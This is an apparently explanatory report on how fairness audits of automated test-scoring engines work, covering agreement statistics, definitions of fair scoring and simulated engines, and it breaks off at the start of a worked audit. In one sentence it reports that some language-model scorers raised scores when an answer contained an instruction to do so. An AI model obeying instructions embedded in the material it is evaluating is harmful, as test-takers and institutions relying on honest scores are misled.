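# Fairness audits of automated scoring in high-stakes educational tests

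## How machines score written answers, and what a fairness audit compares

In automated scoring, a computer program called a scoring engine scores written or spoken answers in a test. It gives the same kind of score as a trained human rater would, such as 3 out of 5 for an email or 4 out of 6 for an essay. Johnson and McCaffrey note in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement* that engines score tens of millions of answers by schoolchildren in the United States, and that some states have moved to scoring all the answers in their school tests this way. They also list among the tests that use engines the GMAT and GRE, which business and graduate schools use for admissions, and three tests of English: the TOEFL, the Duolingo English Test and the Pearson Test of English.

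A fairness audit checks whether an engine treats some test-takers worse than others. The auditor collects answers that both people and the engine have scored, sorts them, most often by the writer's demographic group, and checks whether the engine scores any group of answers consistently higher or lower than people do.

### One answer's way through a test

Applicants to foreign universities write an email as part of the TOEFL iBT, which the testing organisation ETS redesigned for January 2026. *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the rubric for scoring these emails from 0 to 5. It sets out what earns each score, based on how well the content serves the email's purpose, how varied the language is, whether the tone suits the occasion, and how many errors there are. To write the rubrics, ETS staff sorted trial answers into quarters by the writers' general proficiency,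 drew samples from each quarter, and wrote down what distinguished the more successful answers from the less successful ones. They then tried the criteria on further answers and revised them.

The human raters are mostly experienced teachers or language specialists. They train online, pass a certification test, and must pass another short test at the start of every scoring session. The engine measures features of each email, such as the number of sentences, the similarity to the question, grammatical errors, and the hedging words that signal politeness. ETS uses a statistical procedure to work out how those features map onto the raters' scores. To check the result, ETS had two raters score a random sample of 1,914 writing answers and 1,521 speaking answers, and compared their scores with the engine's.

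In live testing, the engine scores the writing and speaking answers, and human ratings are used to train and oversee it, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2025). Raters intervene when the engine's confidence is low, and they regularly review a random sample. ETS adds the email's points to those from the other writing tasks, then converts the raw total, which runs from 0 to 20, to a band from 1 to 6 in steps of a half. Universities use the bands to help decide whom to admit, and language programmes use them to help decide who may leave an English class. An applicant who falls half a band below a university's minimum may be refused admission.

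### Construct, human score, true score, machine score

The construct is the knowledge or skill that the test-makers want to measure. For the TOEFL, it is the ability to use English in academic and daily life. Anything else that affects a score is construct-irrelevant, such as a rater's tiredness, or the length of an essay when the rubric gives no credit for length.

The human score, H, is the score that one trained rater gives an answer under the rubric. Another rater might well give a different one. Measurement specialists therefore define a true score, T, as the average score the answer would get over all possible trained raters, and write

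H = T + error,

where the error averages out to zero over raters and has no connection with T. The reliability of a single human score is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between answers, Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(error)). Nobody can observe T. But if two raters score the same answers independently, the differences between them reveal how large the error typically is, and this is why testing programmes pay to have a subset scored twice. The machine score, M, is what the engine gives the same answer.

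### Three kinds of engine

The oldest engines use regression to predict scores from things a computer can count. In the 1960s the American researcher Ellis Page used 30 such measures, including the number of words, the average sentence length and the number of commas, to predict the scores that people had given to essays. They accounted for about half the variation in human scores. ETS's e-rater, as Johnson and McCaffrey describe it, uses Page's method with ten better features: rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style, two measures of organisation and development, two of vocabulary, and two of how closely the essay resembles others at each score level. Anyone with access to such an engine can see how much each feature counts towards the score. This is harder with engines that use thousands of short word and letter sequences.

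To build a fine-tuned neural model, a developer takes a language model already trained on a large amount of general text and trains it further on human-scored answers, adjusting its internal weights until its output comes close to the raters' scores. Nobody chooses the features. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) describes fine-tuned BERT, a fairly small language model, as the standard baseline. Such models do well on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models reach 0.78 to 0.80 on ASAP 2.0, a public collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, compared with 0.745 between two human raters. The training set need not be huge. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated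 essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) describes an experiment with 480 TOEFL essays written in answer to two questions. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on essays from only one of the questions reached a QWK of 0.78, well ahead of the more capable GPT-4 without such training.

In few-shot scoring, a general language model gets no further training. It receives the rubric, the answer and a few scored examples in its prompt, and returns a score. With no examples, the method is called zero-shot scoring. Few-shot scoring is easy to set up, but human scores enter only through the examples, so the model may use the scale differently from the raters. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, gave GPT-4 the rubric but no scored examples and compared it with e-rater. GPT-4's agreement with human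 raters was 0.76 against e-rater's 0.88 on GRE essays, 0.67 against 0.84 on the Praxis test, and 0.55 against 0.60 on the TOEFL. They also found that GPT-4 did not always give the same answer the same score, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and that some models raised their score when the answer contained an instruction to do so.

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) collects comparisons in which fine-tuned models did better than general models on short answers, but most of those general models, like GPT-4, are now old. The newer evidence is mixed. Rangel and Davalos tested 22 current models on ASAP 2.0, giving them only the rubric. The best of the 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, reached a QWK of 0.604 on 1,000 essays. Claude Fable 5.1, a proprietary model, reached 0.748, level with human raters, but on only 50 essays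 and with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.85. It is hard to tell from these results whether the strongest general models have caught up with fine-tuned ones.

### What the agreement statistics measure

Ten invented answers, each scored from 1 to 5 by two raters and an engine, are enough to show how the usual statistics work. Five of the writers belong to group A and five to group B.

| Answer | Group | First rater | Second rater | Engine |
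|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | A | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers on which two scores coincide. Between the first rater and the engine it is six out of ten, or 60 per cent. It makes no distinction between a miss of one point and a miss of four, which is the defect that QWK repairs:

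QWK = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference if the same scores were paired at random).

The engine is one point away from the first rater on four answers, so the average squared difference is 0.4. Pairing the scores at random would give 4.4. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.4/4.4, or 0.91, which most testing programmes would welcome. Against the second rater, exact agreement rises to 80 per cent, but QWK falls to 0.83 because the two remaining disagreements are of two points each. The engine's scores are the same in both comparisons, so the change in results comes entirely from the human scores.

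The proportional reduction in mean squared error, PRMSE, tries to take the yardstick's own error out of the calculation. It estimates how much of the variance in true scores the machine scores account for:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of M as an estimate of T) / Var(T).

Both quantities are estimated from the double-scored answers. Half the average squared difference between the two raters gives the error variance of one rating, here 0.2. Averaging two ratings halves that to 0.1. The two-rater averages in the table have a variance of 2.33, and subtracting 0.1 gives an estimated true-score variance of 2.23. The engine's mean squared distance from those averages is 0.5, and subtracting the same 0.1 gives an estimated mean squared distance from the true scores of 0.4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.4/2.23, or 0.82.

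Ten answers are far too few for this in practice. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend at least 1,000 double-scored answers, or perhaps 500 where raters agree well. To show why the correction matters, they simulated 10,000 answers with known true scores, one fixed set of machine scores, and raters of varying consistency. The correlation between the machine scores and the average of two raters ranged from 0.69 with poor raters to 0.86 with good ones, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the known value of 0.80. In a 2023 ETS memorandum, Casabianca noted that the field had no widely accepted criterion for a sufficient PRMSE.

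Manna and colleagues report that automated TOEFL writing scores correlate at 0.86 with the average of two raters, while the raters correlate at 0.85 with each other. For speaking, the figures are 0.89 and 0.96. Corrected for rater error, the machine scores could account for about 80 per cent of the true-score variance in writing and 81 per cent in speaking, if the raters' errors are independent. The two engines therefore do about equally well. The speaking engine looks worse in the uncorrected comparison because the speaking raters agree more closely with each other.

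Rater error also limits how closely an engine can agree with human scores. Uto shows that even an engine that predicted every true score perfectly would reach a QWK of only about the square root of the human scores' reliability. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, this estimated maximum averages 0.82, while agreement between two human raters is only 0.50. An engine can exceed the human–human figure on these essays and still be far from the true scores.

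### Why agreement does not settle fairness

Across the ten answers, each rater's average score is 3.0 for group A and 3.0 for group B. The engine's averages are 3.4 for A and 2.6 for B, a gap of 0.8 of a point between two groups whose work the raters judged equally good. Yet the engine's QWK against the first rater is 0.91, the same as the QWK between the two raters. This is possible because the formulas for exact agreement, QWK and PRMSE don't include group membership.

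Scoring errors that affect a small group are the hardest to detect from overall agreement. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of test-takers and the engine scores each of them one point too low. That adds 0.05 to the average squared difference and, if scores are spread as in the table, lowers QWK by about 0.01.

Real engines can also agree well with human scorers overall and still score some groups differently. In 2021 the US Department of Education ran a contest to score reading answers from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national school survey. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes one eighth-grade question on which the entries averaged a respectable QWK of 0.78. For English learners, however, the machine and human means on that question differed by 0.18 of a standard deviation, which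 is enough to call for investigation. The fine-tuned models in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) scored well above the human agreement baseline but still had larger group differences than expected.

In a later contest on mathematics answers, however, the top three entries averaged a QWK above 0.93 and showed no bias in any major demographic group. Bulut and colleagues think that high accuracy and small group differences tend to go together. This is plausible, since near-perfect agreement leaves little room for a large gap in a large group. The argument is much weaker for small groups, or for engines with a QWK near 0.8.

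### The three things an audit needs, and the trouble with one of them

Every audit needs a machine score, a reference score to compare it with, and a way of grouping test-takers or answers. The reference may be one rater's score, the average of two, an expert's score, or a statistical estimate of T. Audits usually group test-takers by demographics, and the most common check, the standardized mean difference, compares a group's average machine score with its average human score. Auditors can also group answers by quality. In the table, the engine matches the first rater on every answer scored 1, 3 or 5 and on none scored 2 or 4, a pattern that neither the overall statistics nor the group averages would show. Rangel and Davalos found something similar on real essays. One model's scores averaged only 0.01 below the raters', but like all the open-weight models, it bunched its scores in the middle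 of the scale. Essays that raters scored 6 got 4.0 on average, and essays they scored 1 got 2.15.

The weak point is the reference score, because it is a human judgment. Johnson and McCaffrey assume that the human ratings are fair, and insist that someone check this before using their methods. T is the average over all possible raters, so if raters in general mark down a certain dialect, the penalty is part of T. Extra ratings do not help, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. Uto acknowledges this limit for his own ceilings. An engine that copies the raters' prejudice will therefore pass an audit against their scores, while one that corrects it will look biased.

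Human raters may stray from the construct by rewarding essay length. On ASAP 2.0, length has a rank correlation of 0.73 with human scores and 0.42 with the typical open-weight model's scores. Rangel and Davalos point out that an engine gets a higher QWK for reproducing the raters' reliance on length, and that models that give length less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes. Longer essays may also be better essays, and the correlation alone cannot separate the two explanations.

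Auditors can check and improve the human scores they use as a reference. Casabianca and colleagues advise comparing how well raters agree within each group, and suggest that subject experts' scores may be closer to the true score than those of a large and uneven pool of raters. Comparing agreement shows which groups' work raters score erratically, but it doesn't detect a bias the raters share, because two raters who both take a point off the same student still agree.

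## Theory and simulation: definitions of fair scoring and the statistics that test them

An auditor who accepts the human scores as a sound reference still has to decide what it means to treat groups alike. There are several reasonable definitions, and two engines that match the raters equally well overall may each be fair under one definition and unfair under another.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

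Johnson and McCaffrey adapt three definitions of fairness from machine learning research to tests. Each is a condition on the machine score M, the true score T and the group G. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar | means "among answers with the same".

- Independence, M ⊥ G: machine scores have the same distribution in every group.
- Separation, M ⊥ G | T: among answers with the same true score, machine scores have the same distribution in every group.
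- Sufficiency, T ⊥ G | M: among answers with the same machine score, true scores have the same distribution in every group.

Suppose every answer on a test has a true score of either 4 (strong) or 2 (weak), and an engine gives each answer a 4 or a 2. Groups A and B each wrote 200 answers. Group A wrote 140 strong answers and group B wrote 60. The table shows three invented engines, one for each definition.

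| Definition satisfied | Group | Strong, scored 4 | Strong, scored 2 | Weak, scored 4 | Weak, scored 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Independence | B | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Separation | A | 126 | 14 | 6 | 54 |
| Separation | B | 54 | 6 | 14 | 126 |
| Sufficiency | A | 135 | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Sufficiency | B | 45 | 15 | 5 | 135 |

The independence engine gives a 4 to exactly half the answers in each group, so it must score at least 40 strong answers from A too low and at least 40 weak answers from B too high.

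The separation engine gives a 4 to 90 per cent of strong answers and 10 per cent of weak answers in both groups. But about 95 per cent of the answers it scores 4 in group A are strong, compared with 79 per cent in group B, so a 4 is weaker evidence of quality in group B.

With the sufficiency engine, scores of 4 and 2 are each right 90 per cent of the time in both groups. But its errors put individual writers in B at a disadvantage, because their strong answers have a 25 per cent chance of getting a 2, compared with less than 4 per cent for strong answers from A.

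A test-taker has good reason to want separation, because it means equally good work gets equal treatment. A university that only sees the scores has more use for sufficiency, because it means a given score is equally good evidence about every applicant. Overall agreement doesn't distinguish the two engines, because both score 360 of the 400 answers correctly and have a QWK of 0.80.

Separation is close to differential item functioning, an idea that test-makers have used for decades to check individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning if test-takers of equal ability, but from different groups, have different chances of getting it right. Separation applies the same comparison to the scoring engine, but for answers of equal quality instead of test-takers of equal ability. An engine violates separation if its scores are much more erratic for one group, even if they are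 right on average for both.

Both definitions apply to a single answer, but most tests add up scores from several. Johnson and McCaffrey show that if every question satisfies separation or sufficiency, the whole test is fair in the same sense, but a test can also be fair in that sense when some of its questions are not. For example, an engine may miss part of what raters reward in a particular essay, but the total score can still be fair if that part reflects only general writing ability.

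### Why tests do not aim for equal scores

Johnson and McCaffrey reject independence as too strict for tests. If one group's answers really are better, an engine can equalise the scores only by marking that group down or the other group up. In the example, the engine that did this gave 80 wrong scores, twice as many as either of the other two.

In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) also expect some differences between groups because social, economic and educational resources are unequally distributed. They call for investigating whether anything construct-irrelevant contributes to a difference large enough to matter. One of their examples is a test of English, where people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage. They consider this advantage allowable because it is relevant to understanding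 English.

Independence is also too easy to satisfy. An engine that ignored the answers and drew scores at random would meet it perfectly.

The best argument for caring about equal scores anyway is that the differences may come from unequal schooling. Johnson and McCaffrey quote the assessment writers Gipps and Stobart, who hold that even an impartial test is hard to call fair if students did not first have an equal opportunity to learn. This seems right as a criticism of how schools prepare students, or of how universities use scores. It is less convincing as a specification for a scoring engine, since altering the scores would not teach anyone to write and would make the difference in schooling harder to see. Without independence, however, both remaining definitions depend on T, and therefore on raters who do not share a prejudice.

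### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

The conflict in the example also arises with other numbers. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when specialists in school and job testing proposed rival definitions of fairness and found that no test could meet all of them. The argument revived in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, which violates separation. The program's developer, describing the same scores, replied that Black and white defendants with equal scores reoffended at the same rate, which is what sufficiency requires.

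Smola and Smola prove a general version for outcomes with two values, such as strong and weak. If the groups have different shares of strong answers, no informative score can satisfy two of the three definitions unless it is perfect.

Suppose an engine satisfied both on the 400 answers. For each machine score, let f be the share of answers with that score that are strong. Under sufficiency, f is the same in both groups. The average of f over all answers in a group must equal the group's share of strong answers, which is 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, so the two averages differ by 0.4.

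Under separation, strong answers have the same distribution of machine scores in both groups, and so do weak answers. The average of f is therefore some number s over strong answers and some number w over weak answers, whichever group they come from. The group averages are then 0.7s + 0.3w and 0.3s + 0.7w, which differ by 0.4(s − w). For that difference to equal 0.4, s − w must be 1. Since s and w lie between 0 and 1, s must be 1 and w must be 0, so the machine scores always distinguish strong answers from weak ones.

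Scoring engines make mistakes and groups differ, so an auditor will nearly always find that an engine violates at least one of the two definitions to some degree. It is therefore more useful to measure how large the violation is than to test whether one exists. A very accurate engine can come close to satisfying both definitions, but the conflict between them grows as accuracy falls or as the groups differ more.

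Smola and Smola's paper takes its name from a stronger theorem, which shows that if two groups' data differ at all, a scoring system that passes any finite list of group comparisons would still fail some other comparison. This is less alarming for tests because many of the remaining comparisons resemble independence, which a scoring system ought to fail when the groups differ in skill. But it does mean that a clean audit is evidence only about the comparisons the auditor made.

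### Williamson's four checks and the standardized mean difference

In practice, audits seldom begin from these definitions. Most follow guidelines from three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). They suggested four checks for subgroups:

1. The standardized mean difference between machine and human scores should be small in every group, with an absolute value below 0.10.
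2. The association between machine and human scores should be similar across groups.
3. The auditor should estimate the reliability of the test scores for each group.
4. Machine scores should predict some outside measure about equally well in each group.

The standardized mean difference, or SMD, for group g is

SMD = (mean of M in g − mean of H in g) / s,

where s is a standard deviation. Williamson and colleagues pooled the human and machine standard deviations by taking the square root of the average of their squares. Johnson and McCaffrey think the human standard deviation may be better where machine scores replace human ones. In the ten-answer table used earlier to illustrate agreement, group A's machine mean was 3.4 and its human mean 3.0. The first rater's scores for the group have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the SMD is 0.4/1.41, or 0.28. That is nearly three times the limit.

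The SMD was the only one of the four checks with a numerical target, and Johnson and McCaffrey consider it the only direct test for bias. The others are harder to interpret. For instance, the correlation between machine and human scores can be lower in one group simply because its answers vary less in quality. The SMD also needs only one human score per answer, because rater errors average out over a large group.

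Software and contest rules then helped make the SMD the usual check. Madnani and colleagues built it into RSMTool, a free program whose reports on scoring engines include the SMD for every subgroup. The Department of Education's contest for scoring reading answers required the SMD as its only fairness check. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) observes that studies of subgroups in working tests have mostly compared means and paid much less attention to whether scores are equally dependable.

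### The gap that a group-blind engine produces

An engine satisfies separation if its score depends on the quality of an answer and not on who wrote it. Johnson and McCaffrey show that such an engine usually still has a nonzero SMD in at least one group.

Let T have an overall mean of zero, let m be the mean true score of one group, and let r be the correlation between M and T. Assume that M is the best linear prediction of T, meaning that rescaling or shifting M would not bring it closer to T on average.

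A best prediction is cautious. The engine has incomplete information about each answer, so it minimises its error by keeping its scores nearer the overall mean than the true scores are. For a best linear prediction, the variance of M is exactly r² times the variance of T, and so is the covariance of M with T. The average machine score for answers with true score T is therefore

E[M | T] = r²T.

Because the engine is blind to group, this holds in every group. Averaging over a group with mean true score m gives a mean machine score of r²m. The human scores average m, since rater errors cancel. The expected gap is

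r²m − m = m(r² − 1).

If r² = 0.8, m = 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, the group's human mean is 0.5, its machine mean is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its SMD is −0.10. The SMD reaches the threshold even though the engine does not respond to group membership. A group half a standard deviation below average would have an SMD of +0.10.

The example is realistic, since ETS's figures for its TOEFL engines imply an r² of roughly 0.8. A blind engine reaches the threshold when a group is one standard deviation from the mean if r² is 0.9, but a quarter of a standard deviation is enough if r² is 0.6.

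The 400 invented answers give the same result. Of all the answers that the separation engine scores 4, 90 per cent are strong, so the best prediction of their true score is 3.8. For the answers it scores 2, the best prediction is 2.2. If it reported 3.8 and 2.2 instead of 4 and 2, group A's machine mean would be 3.256 against a true mean of 3.4, a gap of −0.144. The formula also gives this gap, since A's mean is 0.4 above the overall mean of 3, the correlation between machine and true scores is 0.8, and 0.4 × (0.8² − 1) = −0.144. The sufficiency engine, reporting the same two values, would have no gap in either group.

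Johnson and McCaffrey point out that the SMD tests sufficiency, and only when M is the best available prediction of T. A non-zero SMD then shows that sufficiency fails, but not that separation fails. Most people have separation in mind when they ask whether an engine is biased against a group.

Johnson and McCaffrey attribute Williamson and colleagues' recommendation of the check to ETS's practice at the time, which was to score with linear regression and often rescale the machine scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. Rescaling reverses some of the regression's pull toward the mean. If R is the correlation between a single human score and T, the gap for a blind engine becomes m(r/R − 1). This is zero when r equals R, which means the engine correlates with a rater exactly as well as a second rater does. The check therefore worked for engines about as accurate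 as a human rater.

It works less well for engines that are more consistent than a single rater. Suppose two raters correlate at 0.64, which makes R = 0.8, and r² stays at 0.8, so that r = 0.894. For the group with m = 0.5, stretching a blind engine's scores then changes the gap from −0.10 to +0.06, turning a penalty into a bonus. Developers have other reasons for choosing how to scale scores. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that matching the human mean and standard deviation gives the highest QWK, while a different scale minimises squared error.

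An auditor can estimate how large a gap to expect from a blind engine. The usual estimate of r, given by Casabianca and colleagues, is the correlation between machine and human scores divided by the square root of the correlation between two raters' scores, and m is estimated from the human scores. If the observed gap is close to m(r² − 1), or to m(r/R − 1) for stretched scores, the auditor has little reason to suspect that the engine responds to group membership. A much larger gap, or one in the opposite direction, needs another explanation.

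A case in ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* shows why this is worth doing. An engine scored five short social studies questions, and on two of them a racial or ethnic group had an SMD above 0.10. The testing programme accepted an SMD of 0.12 on one question because the group was small and a review found nothing wrong with the question. It stopped counting the other question, where the SMD was 0.145, the group was large and the wording looked troublesome. The engine was also very inaccurate on that question, with an estimated r² of 0.30. At that accuracy, a blind engine that makes best linear predictions would produce a gap of 0.145 for any group about a fifth of a standard deviation from the mean. Dropping the question was sensible either way, but the SMD alone was not enough to tell whether the fault lay in how the engine treated the group or in how badly it scored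 everyone.

### Four artificial engines

Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, tested the statistics on engines they had designed themselves, so they knew in advance how fair each one was. They used 26,710 spoken answers from 4,452 people who had taken a large test of English. Each person had answered six questions, speaking for 45 seconds or a minute on each. The sample had 742 native speakers each of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, so that no language would dominate the training data. Everyone had taken one of two versions of the test that were used in all the regions.

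Trained raters had scored the answers from 1 to 4. Only about 6 per cent of the answers had two scores, and the raters' scores correlated at 0.66. Loukina and colleagues treated the human scores as the truth. They trained each engine by linear regression on three quarters of the answers and tested it on the remaining 6,768. The engines differed only in what went into the regression:

- The random engine used a random number. Its correlation with human scores was about zero.
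- The perfect engine used the human score plus a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its correlation was 0.97.
- The almost perfect engine used the human score plus more noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its correlation was 0.83.
- The country engine used only the speaker's native country and the country where the speaker took the test. Its correlation was 0.44.

The first three engines had no information about language beyond what the human score carried. Loukina and colleagues ran each of them ten times and averaged the results, in case one draw of the noise favoured a language. The country engine was unfair by design, since it never used the answer. To calculate SMDs, they standardized the human and machine scores separately and took the difference between the two means for each language.

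| Native language | Mean human score | Random | Perfect | Almost perfect | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.74 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.40 |
| German | 3.35 | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.93 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |
| Korean | 2.63 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Spanish | 2.92 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.27 |

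The country engine fails for all six languages, as it should, but the almost perfect engine also fails for two. By the usual rule, it underscores German speakers and overscores Japanese speakers, although it could not distinguish them.

The cause was that the engine's errors varied with the quality of the answer. Raters had given 80 per cent of all answers a 2 or a 3. Because the input was noisy and few answers were at the extremes, the regression's predictions shifted towards the middle of the scale. It overscored the weakest answers and underscored the best, whoever the speaker was, and the groups had very different shares of weak and strong answers.

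| Human score | Almost perfect engine's average error, in standard deviations | Share of German speakers' answers | Share of Japanese speakers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.35 | 0% | 11% |
| 2 | +0.17 | 5% | 52% |
| 3 | −0.05 | 54% | 34% |
| 4 | −0.29 | 41% | 2% |

These figures are enough to reconstruct the SMDs. Multiplying each error by the German share and summing gives −0.14, and the Japanese shares give +0.10. The reported values are −0.13 and +0.11, so the mix of strong and weak answers fully accounts for both gaps, within rounding.

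Johnson and McCaffrey's algebra gives the same result. When both sets of scores are standardized and the human score counts as the truth, the gap for a blind engine is m(r − 1). The German speakers' mean is about 0.79 standard deviations above average, so their gap is 0.79 × (0.83 − 1), or −0.13. Without standardizing, the formula is m(r² − 1), which predicts that the German mean falls by 0.19 points, from 3.35 to 3.16, the same fall that Loukina and colleagues report.

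The SMD for the fall of 0.19 points also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Dividing by the standard deviation of all the human scores, about 0.75, gives an SMD of −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation of the German speakers' human scores alone gives about −0.33. Standardizing the two sets of scores first gave −0.13. All three are recognisable versions of the SMD, so a single limit of 0.10 does not mean the same thing for each.

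To check their explanation, Loukina and colleagues drew 450 answers per language from the test set, with the same mix of human scores in each language. The SMDs of the random, perfect and almost perfect engines fell below 0.02 in absolute value, while those of the country engine stayed high. This is good evidence that differences in the mix had caused the false alarms. The evidence is weaker at the ends of the scale, because each language could contribute only as many 1s and 4s as the language with the fewest had. About 80 per cent of the matched answers had a score of 3, 5 per cent had a 4, and 1 per cent had a 1, which is four or five answers per language.

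By the same arithmetic, an engine with a real bias can pass if a group's mix offsets that bias. Adding 0.13 of a standard deviation to every German speaker's score in the almost perfect engine would bring the German SMD to zero. The engine would pass, even though it would give German speakers higher scores than anyone else for equally good answers.

The almost perfect engine can still do harm. It satisfies separation, but it lowers the scores of top-scoring answers by an average of 0.29 of a standard deviation, and German speakers give many more of those answers. Loukina and colleagues accept that German speakers as a group would lose out if a test switched to this engine, particularly if anyone compared old scores with new ones. They argue that the remedy is to make the engine more accurate, above all at the ends of the scale, because developers would find nothing odd in how it handles German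 accents. Separation permits such errors as long as they affect every group alike, but quality-conditioned fairness rules them out because it requires equal accuracy at every level of response quality.

### Three regression measures

Because the SMD mixes several questions, Loukina and colleagues proposed three measures to separate them, adapted from fairness definitions that Richard Berk and colleagues had collected for criminal justice. Each measure is an R², the share of the variation in scoring error that native language accounts for, so zero is ideal.

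Overall score accuracy (OSA) measures whether the engine is equally accurate for every group. The auditor squares the error, (M − H)², for each answer and regresses the squared errors on native language. Squaring removes the direction of the error, so a group that the engine scores erratically will stand out even if its positive and negative errors cancel.

Overall score difference (OSD) measures whether the engine scores some groups higher or lower than the raters do. The auditor regresses the plain error, M − H, on native language. The SMD measures nearly the same thing.

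Conditional score difference (CSD) concerns whether speakers of equal proficiency get different machine scores. The auditor first regresses M − H on the human score alone, then adds native language and records how much R² rises. This is the closest of the three to separation.

The results below are for the whole test set and for the sample with equal mixes of scores. A dash means that language had no statistically significant effect.

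| Engine | OSA | OSD | CSD | OSA, equal mix | OSD, equal mix | CSD, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0% | 18.9% | – | – | – | – |
| Perfect | – | 1.2% | – | – | – | – |
| Almost perfect | 0.3% | 5.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Country | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 35.2% | 35.4% |

On the whole test set, only CSD gave the right answer for all four engines. OSD nearly reversed the right answers. The country engine had the best OSD, better even than the perfect engine's, because it gave speakers roughly the average score for their country, so its errors nearly cancelled out within each language. The random engine had the worst OSD because it gave every group about the same average score, which was too low for German speakers and too high for Japanese speakers.

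OSA did not identify the biased engine either. By that measure the country engine treated the languages more equally than the random one did.

When the language groups had equal mixes of scores, OSD and CSD agreed almost exactly. Every group in that sample had a mean human score of 2.9, but the country engine still gave German speakers high scores and Japanese speakers low ones, and its OSD rose from 0.2 to 35.2 per cent. The two measures conflict only when the groups' score distributions differ and the engine makes errors.

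The two worst engines also show that neither separation nor sufficiency alone guarantees much. The random engine ignores the answer but satisfies separation, because its scores are unrelated to group at any level of quality. The country engine, which scores the speaker's origin, nearly satisfies sufficiency. Speakers with the same machine score mostly come from the same places and share a language, so there is hardly any group difference left to find. An audit therefore has to establish that the engine is accurate as well as fair by some definition.

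Loukina and colleagues do not rank the definitions in general. They suggest that equal accuracy might matter most if a system runs separately in many countries and nobody compares scores across borders. In a high-stakes international test, they would not accept an engine that fails on CSD, however well it does on OSA. Their argument is persuasive for such tests, because the purpose of the scores is to compare people from different countries.

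R² is limited as a scale for fairness, however, because it gives a share of the engine's error rather than a number of points. The perfect engine's 1.2 per cent is a small share of a very small error. Like QWK, R² also changes very little when a large error affects only a small group, although the six languages here had equal numbers of speakers. An auditor therefore also needs the average error for each group.

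A more serious weakness of CSD is that it compares people with the same human score H, whereas separation concerns people with the same true score T. Suppose the mean true scores of two groups are one point apart, and the reliability of a human score within each group is 0.7. Among answers with the same human score, the true scores will still differ by 0.3 of a point on average, because a 3 from the stronger group is more likely to be a good answer scored by a harsh rater. An engine that reproduced every true score would therefore give the stronger group 0.3 more at each human score, and CSD would make it look biased. This problem could not show up in the simulation because Loukina and colleagues built the perfect and almost perfect engines from H itself. On real answers, where their raters' scores correlated at only 0.66, it could be substantial. Johnson and McCaffrey correct for rater error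 so that they compare answers with the same true score.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) applied the three measures to several engines that score a French language test, and found no bias by gender, task or language of use in the main collection of essays. It found small effects among essays on which the raters agreed poorly. Language of use accounted for up to 20 per cent of the variation by OSA, 15 per cent by OSD and 11 per cent by CSD, depending on the engine. The engines may score those essays differently, but unreliable human scores can also produce a non-zero CSD when the engine is unbiased.

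## One audit from start to finish: three reading questions in a school test

Johnson and McCaffrey designed their tests to distinguish an engine's bias from the noise in human scores, and tried them on a large reading test for middle school students. They used three questions about a passage on the habitat and behaviour of an animal species. Question 1 asked for evidence from the passage about a claim, and question 2 asked for two pieces of evidence, both on three-point scales. Question 3, on a four-point scale, asked students to compare two position statements and argue whether one was more persuasive.

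Questions 1 and 2 had about 18,500 answers each, and question 3 had about 16,200. Each answer went to one randomly assigned rater for scoring. A second rater also scored about 5 per cent of the answers, or roughly 925 for each of the first two questions and 810 for the third.

### An engine that counts letter pairs

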